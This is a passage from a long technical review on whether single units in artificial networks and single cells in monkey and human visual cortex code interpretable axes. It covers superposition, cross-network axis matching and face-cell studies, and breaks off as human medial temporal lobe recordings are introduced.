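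Dorrell and colleagues applied the idea to two conflicting studies of grid cells, which track an animal's position. The cells kept a purely spatial code when rewards could appear anywhere, even though some places were more likely than others. When rewards stayed in fixed places, the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. The range condition accounts for both outcomes, while independence accounts for neither, because position and reward were correlated in both experiments. However, the explanation came after the recordings, and the experiments differed in other ways.

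A unit can also look mixed because the experimenter measured the wrong properties. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated. Each unit followed one object, but the units for the third object seemed to respond to both of the others if the experimenter knew of only those two. Similarly, a face unit that follows only wrinkles would seem to mix age and grey hair if the experimenter measured only those two properties.

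### What training a classifier determines

The energy argument assumes that a layer already responds linearly to the factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) offers a reason why a network trained to name objects would respond this way in the layer just before the classifier's final weights. Under assumptions about how the underlying factors generate images and classes, a network that reaches the optimum of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, recovers the factors up to a linear map. If **s** holds the factors and **h** the activations, then **h** = **As** for some matrix **A**.

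The factors can then be read as directions. When **A** is invertible, each factor exactly equals a weighted sum of units. In the earlier two-unit example, **A** is invertible, with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

The theorem can't guarantee more in general, because the classifier scores class k by **w**ₖ·**h**, where **w**ₖ is that class's weights. If we multiply **h** by any invertible matrix and adjust **w**ₖ to compensate, every score stays the same, and so does the loss. A stricter version of the result narrows **A** to a rotation, but the units can still lie at any angle to the factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* checked for such rotations in simulations of a training task in which every example is its own class.

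No single theorem shows both that classification makes the layer linear in the factors and that non-negativity and penalties on energy use then align single units with those factors. The classification result concerns a perfect optimum, but a real classifier may not reach it, or may discard properties that don't help with its labels.

### More concepts than units

A layer with more concepts than units can't give each concept its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that sharing units can still be worthwhile when concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

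Suppose a layer has one number to represent two features, x₁ and x₂, each of which is positive in 5% of images and zero in the rest. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features back as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If only one feature is present, both readings are correct. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, the readings are 0.3 and 0, both far too low, but if the features are independent, they occur together in only 0.25% of images. A network that reserved the number for x₁ would miss x₂ in 5% of images, twenty times as often. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, features that were nearly always present got their own directions, and features shared directions more as they became rarer.

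The argument is therefore weak for a property like age in a network trained only on faces, since every face has an age and the clashes would be constant. It is stronger for a general image classifier, where most pictures contain no face.

Linda Linsefors accepts only part of this argument. A transformer passes information between layers through a shared vector called the residual stream. Within each block, an MLP reads from this vector, computes with a set of hidden units and writes the result back. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the hidden units, at least in well-trained networks close to full capacity. The residual stream has to carry everything that later layers will need, so the pressure to compress is much greater there. If the hidden units also used overlapping directions,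 the interference would add up to too much noise, and Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Further evidence comes from a decomposition method called VPD, which found fewer active components in the hidden layers than there are units. That count could be too low if the method merges components or misses rare ones.

One toy model seemed to calculate 100 rectified functions with 50 units, which suggested that networks can compute with more features than units. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its performance to the way its noisy residual stream mixed the inputs. This removes an apparent example of computation in superposition but doesn't show that networks never do it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*,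 still assume that models use superposition and that each unit contributes to several features depending on context.

Recent measurements suggest that single units in language models are easier to interpret than many researchers expected. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what units add to a model's output instead of what makes them respond. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One unit promoted the word "John" in response to both a question about a password cracker and one about a Gospel. It would look polysemantic if judged only by what made it respond. A unit could still contribute different concepts on different inputs.

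In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise describe units as sparse and predictable. When inneratom-ai repeated their sparsity test on 23 language models, larger models within a family needed a smaller share of their units for each token, down from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number of units needed still rose about twentyfold. Explanations in terms of single units may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each unit is easy to describe.

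In vision, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the puzzling units of InceptionV1. Klindt and colleagues found directions in another image classifier that can also be explained without superposition. The layer had 256 units, and the directions scored about equally well whether the researchers looked for 128, 256 or 512. The directions therefore scored better than single units even when there were half as many directions as units.

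### Do separate networks arrive at the same axes?

If the coordinates of a layer were arbitrary, two separately trained networks might arrange images in the same way, but we wouldn't expect their individual units to match. Most standard comparisons can't show whether the units match. Procrustes distance, for example, rotates one network's activation space to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch.

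In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) devised a measure that does not allow rotation. They show both networks the same images and correlate the responses of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. If the networks are the same size, the measure pairs units one-to-one to maximize the average correlation. If the sizes differ, it splits each unit's weight among several partners, giving every unit in a network the same total weight. This equal weighting prevents a very large network from looking similar to every other network merely because it contains a match for each of their units.

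Suppose network A has one unit for viewpoint and one for age, while network B has the two mixed units from the earlier example. The Procrustes distance between them is zero, but the best pairing of their units gives an average correlation of only 0.8. This average falls with more units. If a layer had 512 uncorrelated units and a second layer were a random rotation of it, the average would be at most about 0.13.

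Using this measure, Khosla and Williams found that single-unit tuning matched above chance in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to several kinds of brain data and to convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The conference abstract reports no effect sizes, so the match between units could be well above chance and still far from one-to-one.

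Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks of two architectures to classify CIFAR-10 images, with a loss term that pushed one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer tested, the networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately than those pushed away (p < 10⁻⁴, with 20 networks per layer), and the gap grew with depth. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the idea that some axes work better when a nonlinearity is applied to each unit separately. But their measure also responds to changes in the overall arrangement of images, so a network could move away from the reference by damaging that arrangement instead of rotating its axes, and that damage alone might lower its accuracy.

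Low scores can mislead as well. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) proposes that networks may hold the same features in different overlapping arrangements, so that comparing their units understates what they share. Measures that ignore rotation have another weakness. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that when high-variance directions dominate a method, a small shared core can coexist with many directions specific to each network. In the face network of Parde and colleagues, viewpoint lay in low-variance directions, so two networks could score as similar while coding viewpoint differently.

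If networks shared axes, studying units would be worthwhile, because a finding about one network would carry over to others. The shared axes might not match concepts that people have words for. Two networks trained on similar photographs might both contain a unit for age minus greyness, because the same combinations of age and greyness were missing from their data.

### Predictions for correlated properties

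In a layer that meets the conditions of these theorems, age and hair colour should be readable along separate directions unless they are perfectly correlated. Whether they have separate units depends on rare combinations, such as young people with grey hair. Age and viewpoint should be more likely to have separate units, since photographs show people of every age from every angle. The same layer could therefore have some units that respond only to viewpoint and others that mix age and hair colour.

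Superposition also gives a reason to store correlated concepts in separate units, at least when they are sparse. If old faces and grey hair each appear in 5% of a classifier's images with a correlation of 0.5, they appear together in about 2.6%, ten times as often as they would by chance. If one unit stored both, they would interfere with each other ten times as often as two independent concepts of the same frequency. Old faces would interfere less with a rare concept that seldom appears alongside them, and a unit shared by those two would look polysemantic.

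The face network of Parde and colleagues doesn't easily fit the energy argument. Its training photographs surely included men and women at many angles, yet its units mixed gender, viewpoint and identity. The theory may not apply here, because it requires more units than factors. The network had 512 units, and the 58,020 people it was trained on probably differ in more ways than that. Training also rewarded the network only for identity, so nothing forced it to make gender or viewpoint easy to read out.

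Dorrell and colleagues measure how much a unit's response reveals about one factor once all the others are known. This method can test whether a unit follows age, hair or both, but with a natural dataset it is weakest where the theory expects mixing, because the dataset lacks the photographs needed to separate the two, such as one of a 20-year-old with fully grey hair. Someone would have to edit or render that image, and the network's response to such an unfamiliar face might not follow the pattern it learned from real ones.

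## Recordings from monkeys: cells that respond along an axis

The best evidence that single cells code axes comes from monkeys looking at faces. Faces are useful here because experimenters can generate them with chosen features, including combinations that a photograph collection lacks. The cells are in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a part of the temporal lobe involved in recognizing objects. Brain scans of macaques show six small regions there, called face patches. For years, some cells at the far end of this system seemed to detect particular people.

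### Cells that seemed to store individuals

In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) recorded from four of the six patches while two monkeys looked at pictures of 25 people, each from eight angles. In the two middle patches, ML and MF, cells responded more strongly to particular views. In AL, farther forward, cells responded similarly to mirror-image views. Of 215 cells there, 92 responded at least twice as strongly to one full profile as to a frontal face, and their response to the opposite profile was on average 92% as strong as to the first. In AM, the patch farthest forward, the angle of the head made little difference unless the person faced away. As a group, the AM cells responded more similarly to the same person in left profile and looking up than to two different people in left profile. The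 share of cells tuned to identity rose from 19% in the middle patches to 45% in AL and 73% in AM.

Some AM cells were extremely selective. Two of them each responded strongly to only two of the 25 people, from almost every angle except the back, and to none of the 16 faces in a separate set of pictures. Freiwald and Tsao sketched a circuit that would produce such cells, in which early cells each prefer one person in one view and each later cell pools all the views of one person. This would be an exemplar code in the strict sense, highly selective yet tolerant of changes in view.

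Twenty-five people is a small sample, though. Suppose a cell has an axis code but fires only when a face lies more than 1.4 standard deviations above the average along the cell's preferred axis. It will respond to about 8% of faces, or two people in 25, and those two needn't look alike.

The same recordings show how much a cell's label can depend on the pictures used to test it. The faces in the separate set were all frontal, and many of the AL cells that preferred profiles did not seem to be face cells when Freiwald and Tsao tested them with that set. Frontal faces suppressed a fifth of the profile cells, and anyone labelling those cells from that set would have concluded that they respond to anything except faces.

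Leopold, Bondar and Giese (2006), in *Norm-based face encoding by single neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, reported a third pattern, in which responses grow as a face departs from the average face. *A Flexible Neural Representation of Faces in the Human Brain* summarizes the idea as direction from the average face carrying identity and distance carrying distinctiveness. Giese and Leopold's norm-referenced unit works this way. Its response is proportional to **d**·**n** + |**d**|, where **d** is the face's difference from the average and **n** is the unit's preferred direction. For faces that differ from the average at right angles to **n**, the first term is zero and the second grows on both sides of the average, so the response curve is V-shaped.

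| Code | Along the preferred direction | At right angles, through the average face |
|---|---|---|
| Axis | rises throughout | flat |
| Exemplar | rises to the stored face, then falls | bump |
| Norm-referenced | flat on one side of the average, rising on the other | V |

### Mapping a cell's axis

Chang and Tsao needed a space in which every point was a realistic face. They marked 58 landmarks by hand on each of 200 frontal photographs and warped the photographs to a common shape to separate texture from shape. They then used principal component analysis to reduce shape and texture to 25 dimensions each. From the resulting 50-dimensional space they drew 2,000 random faces, about as varied as the real ones, and showed each for 150 milliseconds, three to five times per cell. They recorded from 205 cells in two monkeys, 106 in ML and MF and 99 in AM.

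Each cell's preferred axis was the response-weighted average of these faces:

preferred axis = Σ rₙ**f**ₙ / Σ rₙ

Here **f**ₙ holds the 50 features of face n, measured from the average face, and rₙ is the number of spikes it evoked. Chang and Tsao had removed the correlations between features, so for a linear cell each entry of this average is proportional to the cell's weight on that feature times the feature's variance. The estimate is therefore biased somewhat towards features with high variance. This bias would add a slope at right angles to the estimated axis, so it can't explain a flat response in those directions.

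Firing rose steadily along the axis, from lowest at one extreme to highest at the other. Cells in ML and MF mostly followed shape, and cells in AM mostly followed texture. This helps explain why responses in AM change little when the head turns. A modest turn moves the landmarks more than it alters the texture, so the change falls largely in the null space of a cell whose axis lies among the texture dimensions.

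Chang and Tsao tested full profiles separately, building a matching space of profile faces and showing both frontal and profile faces to 46 AM cells. A cell's axis for frontal faces and its axis for profiles were highly correlated on the texture dimensions. The correlation was stronger in cells that preferred texture than in those that preferred shape.

### The test at right angles

Chang and Tsao measured each AM cell's response along 300 directions at right angles to its preferred axis, using only texture dimensions. The curves, averaged over those directions for each cell, were almost flat.

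For comparison, they simulated exemplar cells that each stored one real face. They matched each simulated cell's noise and sparseness to those of a recorded cell, because responding to few faces can by itself make a cell's bump stronger. These simulated cells produced clear bumps. A second kind of simulated cell stored 81 pictures of one person, from nine views in nine positions, and responded according to the best match. These cells, which are close to the pooling circuit that Freiwald and Tsao had proposed, also produced bumps.

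The recorded cells had flatter tuning across the axis than in both simulations, whether they responded to many faces or to few. The sparsest cells had a steep, strongly curved response along the axis and almost no tuning across it. This explains the long-standing puzzle of why a sparse AM cell may respond to several faces with no obvious resemblance. These faces lie far apart in the cell's null space.

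In the final experiment, Chang and Tsao computed a cell's axis while still recording from it. They then rendered a grid of 144 new faces, which varied along the axis in one dimension of the grid and along the longest perpendicular direction in the other. Across 22 cells, the response varied only 8.5% as much perpendicular to the axis as along it.

The grid also tests the norm-referenced code much better than the random faces do. In a space of 25 equally variable dimensions, moving a random face two standard deviations along one dimension changes its distance from the average face by only about 8%, because the other 24 dimensions already put it far away. V-shaped tuning would therefore be hard to see. On the grid, all other dimensions stay at their average values, and the simplest norm-referenced formula predicts that the response varies about a third as much across the axis as along it. That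 ratio is nearly four times what Chang and Tsao measured. They conclude that their results are inconsistent with V-shaped tuning, but note that Leopold and colleagues had not specifically recorded from AM.

Chang and Tsao compared the two models on 100 held-out faces. The axis model explained 57% of the variance and the exemplar model 42%, while noise limited any model to about 71%. The exemplar model's fairly high score is not very surprising, because a wide enough bump resembles a ramp.

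The choice of feature space mattered more than the choice between ramp-shaped and bump-shaped tuning. When Chang and Tsao replaced their shape and texture dimensions with principal components of the raw pixels, the axis model explained only 30% of the variance. A cell's response is linear only relative to some set of coordinates, so an investigator who had started with the pixels might have dismissed these cells as complicated.

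In a published commentary, Rossion and Taubert (2017) object that the study never establishes a null hypothesis. They ask what result would have counted as failure with 50 dimensions available, and whether a space built from round fruits would have worked as well. The comparisons above answer part of this, since the exemplar model and the pixel components could have matched the axis model but didn't. The study did not test a fruit space, which would have been a stricter control.

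Rossion and Taubert also call the one-cell-one-face code a straw man that nobody in the field took seriously. But in Scientific American's *How We Save Face*, the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga describes the milder version, in which each face-patch neuron was sensitive to a few particular people, as the prevailing theory.

Chang and Tsao's data are not enough to support their claim that the face patches contain no detectors for specific individuals. If one AM cell in a hundred were such a detector, a sample of 99 cells would include none of them 37% of the time. The faces were also synthetic and unfamiliar to the monkeys, and cells may respond differently to familiar faces.

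### Reconstructing the face a monkey saw

The most publicized result was a set of pictures of faces reconstructed from the cells' responses. If every cell has an axis code, the responses of the whole group are **r** = **Sf** + **c**₀, where **f** is the face's features and each row of **S** is one cell's preferred axis, so the features can be estimated from the responses. Chang and Tsao fitted a linear regression on 1,999 faces to predict the 50 features from the cells' responses, then used it to predict the features of the remaining face and rendered a picture from them.

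With all 205 cells, the method picked the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Seventy-eight people recruited online also judged which of two faces a reconstruction resembled. They chose the correct face 88.3% of the time when the alternative was random and 69.6% of the time when it was the closest of 39 other faces.

The reconstructions are weak evidence about whether single cells code axes. Chang and Tsao simulated 2,000 cells that each responded according to distance from one stored face, then applied principal component analysis to the responses. The first 40 components were very nearly linear in the features of the face, although no individual cell was as linear as the leading components. A linear decoder could therefore recover faces from a population of exemplar cells as well. *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding*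 (2018) had a similar limitation with real cells. Fifty-seven ML neurons were enough to tell apart 12 photographs of faces above chance, but the results could not distinguish norm-based from feature-based coding.

Rossion and Taubert's main complaint is that a decoder can succeed with cells that are unimportant for recognition. They cite studies in which monkeys needed hundreds of training trials to tell other monkeys' faces apart, then did worse with new pictures. Turning the faces upside down, which badly impairs people, seemed to affect monkeys little. Removing the cortex of the superior temporal sulcus, where researchers usually record face cells, only slightly impaired the monkeys' recognition of individuals but severely impaired their ability to judge where someone was looking. Rossion and Taubert also doubt that the macaque face patches correspond to the areas people use to recognize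 one another. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) describes several competing proposals for which macaque patch matches which human area.

These objections weaken the claim to have found the code for facial *identity*. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot, so the experiment didn't measure recognition. The objections don't affect the evidence for the shape of the tuning, since a cell can respond along an axis whether or not the monkey uses that response to recognize anyone. Similarly, finding what a unit in an artificial network responds to doesn't show what the network does with that response.

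### Whole faces or parts of faces

Most of Chang and Tsao's dimensions change several parts of the face at once, so the preferred axis looks like a property of the whole face. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, tested this by recombining parts of photographs of ten monkeys into realistic hybrids. They paired every set of eyes with every mouth, every inner face with every outer face, every head with every body and every monkey with every background. With isolated parts and three sizes included, the set had 1,350 images. They recorded from 208 face-selective cells in AM and in AF, another anterior patch. Fine wires implanted in the brain allowed them to follow the same cells for one to two weeks, long enough to show each image at least ten times.

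Responses depended mainly on single parts of the face. In one AM cell, the choice of eyes accounted for 38% of the variance in response, the choice of mouth for 2%, and particular combinations of the two for no more than 2%. An AF cell responded only to images containing one monkey's mouth. Of the 208 cells, 135 had a clear enough preference for the eyes, the mouth or the outer face to be classified. When Waidmann and colleagues transplanted eyes into a different monkey in front of a natural scene, cells that preferred certain eyes mostly kept their preferences, even when the eyes made up only 0.3% of the image.

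Waidmann and colleagues found this surprising because people process faces holistically and because researchers generally expect later visual areas to combine more features. But the near absence of combination effects is just what an axis code predicts. If **f**ₑ describes the eyes and **f**ₘ the mouth, then

r = **c**ₑ·**f**ₑ + **c**ₘ·**f**ₘ + c₀

The two contributions add, so changing the mouth has the same effect whatever the eyes. An exemplar code for whole faces instead multiplies how well the eyes match by how well the mouth matches. In the extreme case, where a cell fires for only one of the 100 pairings of eyes and mouth, the interaction between eyes and mouth accounts for 82% of the variance in the cell's response between images.

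The swaps are therefore evidence against cells tuned to exemplars of whole faces, and are consistent with an axis that has nearly all its weight on one part. They don't show whether a cell responds to variation in that part with a ramp or a bump. Many cells favoured the eyes of only one or two of the ten monkeys, which either a narrow bump in a space of eye shapes or a ramp with a high threshold would produce. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it used ten pairs of eyes and didn't measure their coordinates in that space.

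The finding also suggests another way to interpret Chang and Tsao's result that the average cell was tuned to 6.1 dimensions. A cell that followed only the eyes would respond to every dimension that alters the eyes, and several of the 50 dimensions do. A person labelling cells one at a time might do better with face parts than with principal components, although the label "eyes" doesn't specify which property of the eyes the cell follows.

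### One cell, one factor

The strongest case for reading face cells individually comes from *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2020). The study uses coordinates learned by a network. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent units, and rebuilds the image from them. In a beta-VAE, an extra weight, β, strengthens the part of the training loss that keeps these units independent of one another. After the network is trained on faces, each unit tends to control one recognizable property. Researchers identify that property by varying one unit and looking at the faces the network generates, which show the property's whole range.

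Higgins and colleagues compared such networks with recordings from 159 AM cells in monkeys that viewed 2,100 faces. One cell followed a latent unit for hair thickness, and another followed one for smiling. To measure this across the population, they used a score that is high when a single latent unit accounts for a cell's response and low when the explanation is spread over several units. They also compared a subset of the cells with the recorded population itself and treated the resulting score as the ceiling. The beta-VAE scored about as high.

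They then replaced the recorded cells with artificial ones, each a weighted mixture of the originals. The scores fell significantly, which should not have happened if the cells' axes were an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The beta-VAE also matched the cells better than every alternative, including a face-recognition network and the shape and texture space of Chang and Tsao. Among beta-VAEs, those that separated the properties of faces more cleanly matched the cells better. This relationship is harder to dismiss than a single high score because the networks were not trained on brain data.

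In the last test, Higgins and colleagues kept 62 faces out of the network's training data. They predicted each latent unit from its single best-matching cell, chosen on other data, and used the network to generate the face from those predictions. Twelve cells were enough to produce recognizable pictures. The next-best networks needed twice as many cells and produced worse pictures.

It is less clear how good the match is in absolute terms. Higgins and colleagues divided each cell's highest correlation with any latent unit by the sum of its correlations with all of them. A cell that correlated 0.3 with one unit and 0 with the rest would score perfectly, although that unit explained only 9% of its variance. So the results show that whatever the latent units explain about a cell tends to come from one of them, but the units may still leave much about the cell unexplained. People also choose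 the units' names by looking at rows of generated faces, and they may call a unit "hair" even if it slightly changes the forehead too.

Even so, many AM cells that looked like mixtures of about six properties in a hand-built space lined up with single factors in a learned one. These cells may have been hard to label individually because the list of candidate labels didn't include the right properties.

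### Objects and natural scenes

Most things are harder to arrange in a feature space than faces are, because a chair and a banana have no landmarks in common. Bao and colleagues (2020) extended the axis code to objects by taking the coordinates from the image classifier AlexNet. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) compared the axes that face cells prefer for faces and for objects and found no correlation between them. The two axes diverge about 100 milliseconds after an image appears. The simplest version of the axis code predicts that they should match, because it gives each cell one preferred axis for everything.

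Axes estimated from the cells' responses to objects consistently pointed towards faces, while axes estimated from their responses to faces were more diverse. Someone labelling these cells from a general collection of photographs would therefore tend to label many of them "faces" and miss how they differ.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, published in November 2026, covers earlier visual areas and ordinary images. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues analysed 453 neurons from macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 from V4, an intermediate one. For each cell they fitted a deep network that predicts its response to any image. They kept the models whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the cell's average responses to new images, which left 443 V1 cells and 205 V4 cells. They used these models to predict responses to 1.2 million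 photographs, far more than they could have shown a monkey.

Some cells were sparse, nearly silent except for a few images. Others fired steadily at a blank grey screen, and images could raise or lower their firing. In the axis code, these cells have a large c₀, which leaves room for the response to fall. Karantzas and colleagues concentrated on the non-sparse cells, though they found a continuum between sparse and non-sparse cells.

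For each of these cells, they collected the ten images with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest. The top images resembled one another, as expected, but the bottom images did too, to about the same degree. A V4 cell might be excited by one arrangement of contours or colours and suppressed by another. A cell's least activating images don't have to be similar. When the researchers simulated complex cells, a standard model of V1 neurons that ignore the exact position of an edge, these images had nothing in common.

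The next question was what happens between the two ends. Using a model of human similarity judgments, Karantzas and colleagues measured how much each of 200,000 images resembled a cell's most and least activating images. In many non-sparse V4 cells, the predicted response rose smoothly with similarity to the first and fell with similarity to the second. Similarity here means the cosine between two vectors, so a linear fit to the two similarities is itself an axis code. Writing **p** for the most activating image, **q** for the least activating one and **f** for any other, all scaled to length 1,

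r = α**f**·**p** − β**f**·**q** + c₀ = **f**·(α**p** − β**q**) + c₀

The fit explained an average of 23% of the variance in non-sparse V4 cells and 13% in sparse ones. When random images replaced both ends, it explained 4% and 2%. The 23% is modest, but the method allows only axes that combine two particular image vectors, so an axis fitted freely might explain more. However, Karantzas and colleagues did not check whether responses stay flat at right angles to the axis, so the gradient they found between two features is weaker evidence for an axis code than Chang and Tsao's grids of faces.

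Most of these results also describe the models' predictions. Among the 75 to 150 test images that the monkeys saw repeatedly, the one with the lowest predicted response usually suppressed a non-sparse cell below its baseline. Separately trained models also agreed about which images would produce the highest and lowest responses. Nobody has yet shown the monkeys the least activating images from the large search. A similar arrangement appeared in three visual areas of the mouse, but that evidence also comes mostly from models.

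Searching only for top-activating images would describe the sparse cells fairly well, since replacing their least activating image with a random one made almost no difference to the fit. In the non-sparse cells, it would miss the suppressing feature and so fail to explain why the response to most images lies above or below the baseline. It could also give two different cells the same label, since Karantzas and colleagues found cells that shared their most activating images but not their least activating ones. The feature that excited one cell often suppressed another, and comparing only top images would not reveal this.

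Even after seeing both ends of an axis, a person may not be able to name it. The ends of the eye-height axis are opposites, so anyone who sees both can guess the property that connects them. But Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relationship, such as opposite orientations, between the features that excite a cell and those that suppress it. A cell's axis may run from concave curves to a texture of green dots, and no ordinary word describes being halfway between the two.

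## Recordings from monkeys and people: codes that change, and cells for individuals

To find a cell's preferred axis, an experimenter counts the cell's spikes over a fraction of a second for each of many images, fits one line to the counts and treats the slope as a property of the cell. This averages over images and time, so it works only if the slope is the same for every kind of image and throughout the response. For many face cells in monkeys, the slope depends on the kind of image and changes during the response. In people, researchers have found axes in the visual cortex, but deeper in the brain they have also found cells that respond to a few similar faces, or to one person.

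### Two axes in one cell

Shi, Bi and colleagues reported the mismatch between face axes and object axes in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. They wanted to settle an old dispute about whether face cells process faces in a special way or like any other object. They showed monkeys 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of other things, each for 150 milliseconds, and recorded from 310 visually responsive cells in the face patch ML and 153 in AM. They took the images' coordinates from a late layer of AlexNet and reduced them to 60 dimensions by principal component analysis.

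For each cell, they fitted one line to the responses to objects and another to the responses to faces. They kept the 151 face-selective cells in ML for which both lines predicted responses to new images with some success. Neither line explained any of the variance in responses to the other kind of image. In one cell, the object line explained 62% of the variance for objects and the face line explained 54% for faces, but the two lines pointed in opposite directions.

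The fitted face and object axes would disagree somewhat even in a cell with one axis, because faces occupy only a small part of this space and an axis fitted to them may not fit objects well. To see how much this matters, Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on 126 face-selective AlexNet units from the layer that supplied the coordinates. Each unit's response is nearly a weighted sum of those coordinates, so each unit has one axis by construction. The units' face and object axes were correlated, so the method did not create the divergence in the cells.

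That control covers only cells with linear tuning. A cell with fixed, bump-shaped tuning could also seem to have two axes. For example, a coordinate might be 0 for a typical object and 10 for a typical face, and the cell's response might peak at 8. The response would then rise with the coordinate among objects and fall among faces, most of which lie beyond the peak. The timing of the responses counts against this explanation, since fixed tuning of this kind would produce the falling slope from the first spikes onwards.

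### The switch at 100 milliseconds

Shi and colleagues fitted axes to successive 20-millisecond slices of the response. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the face and object axes both pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie. After that, the object axis did not move, but the face axis rotated until the two were negatively correlated. In the first two dimensions of the space, 62% of ML cells and 57% of AM cells clearly reversed their tuning to faces. The cells also became tuned to finer differences. For example, one cell's new axis ran from faces with close-set eyes and a sharp chin to faces with wide-set eyes and a round chin.

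Shi and colleagues interpret this as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart. This interpretation fits their reconstructions of the faces shown to the monkeys. With a few cells, early responses gave the best reconstructions, but with many cells, later responses did better. A decoder trained on one phase failed completely on the other.

An average over both phases can hide tuning altogether. Suppose a cell's firing rises by 10 spikes per second for each step in eye height during the first 60 milliseconds of its response, then falls by the same amount per step for the next 60. Its average response is flat, and the cell looks untuned. More generally, if the preferred axis is **c**₁ for half of the response and **c**₂ for the other half, the average response, leaving out constants, is

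½(**c**₁·**f**) + ½(**c**₂·**f**) = ½(**c**₁ + **c**₂)·**f**

This is still an axis code with a flat null space, so Chang and Tsao's tests at right angles to the axis remain valid for average responses to faces. But the axes they found may not match the axes in either phase.

Strong firing alone doesn't trigger the switch. On average, the cells responded 1.29 times as strongly to the 100 most effective non-face images as to the 100 least effective faces, yet only the faces changed the axis. Some degraded faces also changed it, despite evoking fairly weak responses. Individual photographs of people and monkeys triggered the switch reliably, dog faces did so less consistently, and objects that look like faces had a weaker effect. Many cells outside the face patches also changed axes for their preferred kind of image, though usually less clearly.

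The reversal came later in AM than in ML, so feedback from AM is unlikely to have caused it in ML. Shi and colleagues suspect that connections within each patch cause it. They trained a model of 100 interconnected units to reverse its response to a constant input, and found that a simple form of lateral inhibition, in which units suppress one another, was enough to produce the reversal. Because they trained the model to reverse, this result is not evidence that the brain works this way.

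### Familiar faces and strangers

Memory also changes the axis. Liang She and colleagues mapped cells' responses to 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces, mixed with 36 that the animals knew from daily contact or from at least a month of pictures and videos. They recorded in AM and in two patches closer to the brain's memory structures: PR, in the perirhinal cortex, and TP, at the tip of the temporal lobe.

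An axis estimated from only 36 familiar faces is noisy, so comparing it directly with the axis for unfamiliar faces would have exaggerated the difference. She and her colleagues therefore estimated another axis from 36 of the unfamiliar faces and compared both with the axis from the remaining 964. In AM, both 36-face axes matched the 964-face axis about equally well until 105 milliseconds after the face appeared, when the axis for familiar faces began to diverge. The same divergence occurred later in PR, and only weakly in TP.

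A general rise or fall in the cells' responsiveness can't explain the divergence, because it would not change the order in which a cell ranks the faces. In AM and PR, the familiar face that excited a cell the most was often in the middle of its ramp for unfamiliar faces. Low-contrast faces, which should weaken responses without reordering them, did not change the axis. The divergence also remained when She and colleagues compared 30 familiar and 30 unfamiliar faces with closely matched features, so differences in appearance probably don't explain it either.

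Before the axes diverged, familiarity took a simpler form. Responses to strangers followed the earlier equation for a group of cells, **r** = **Sf** + **c**₀, in which **S** holds the preferred axes. Early responses to a familiar face were roughly

**r** = **Sf** + **c**₀ + **s**

where the shift **s** was much the same for every familiar face. It raised the firing of some cells and lowered that of others. The direction for reading familiarity lay nearly at right angles to the directions for reading 20 facial features, so the early code kept familiarity and appearance factorized. A decoder trained on strangers could still recover the features of a familiar face, and another decoder could detect familiarity in AM from 95 milliseconds. Later, **S** itself was different for familiar faces, and the decoder trained on strangers did poorly on them.

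The cells' average firing rate, which many earlier studies had taken as the sign of familiarity, depended on the experiment. Familiar faces evoked weaker responses than unfamiliar ones when they made up 34 of 50 faces, but stronger responses when there were 36 of them among 1,000 strangers, even when the pictures were the same. The change of axis was the same in both experiments, but someone labelling cells by firing rate could have labelled the same cell "unfamiliar faces" from one experiment and "familiar faces" from the other.

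She and colleagues also silenced PR with a drug while recording in AM. The strength of AM responses changed markedly, but the axis for familiar faces still diverged, so the divergence does not seem to depend on feedback from PR. They speculate that the divergence helps the brain store more faces. With a purely linear code, a recurrent network, one whose units feed back on one another, can store only about as many items as the code has dimensions. Small nonlinear distortions can raise that limit so that it grows with the number of cells. The recordings are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

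### Cells that respond to one person

The human evidence comes from patients with severe epilepsy whose doctors have implanted electrodes to find where their seizures begin. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory. In each session they first showed a patient about 94 images. They later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of whatever had evoked a response.

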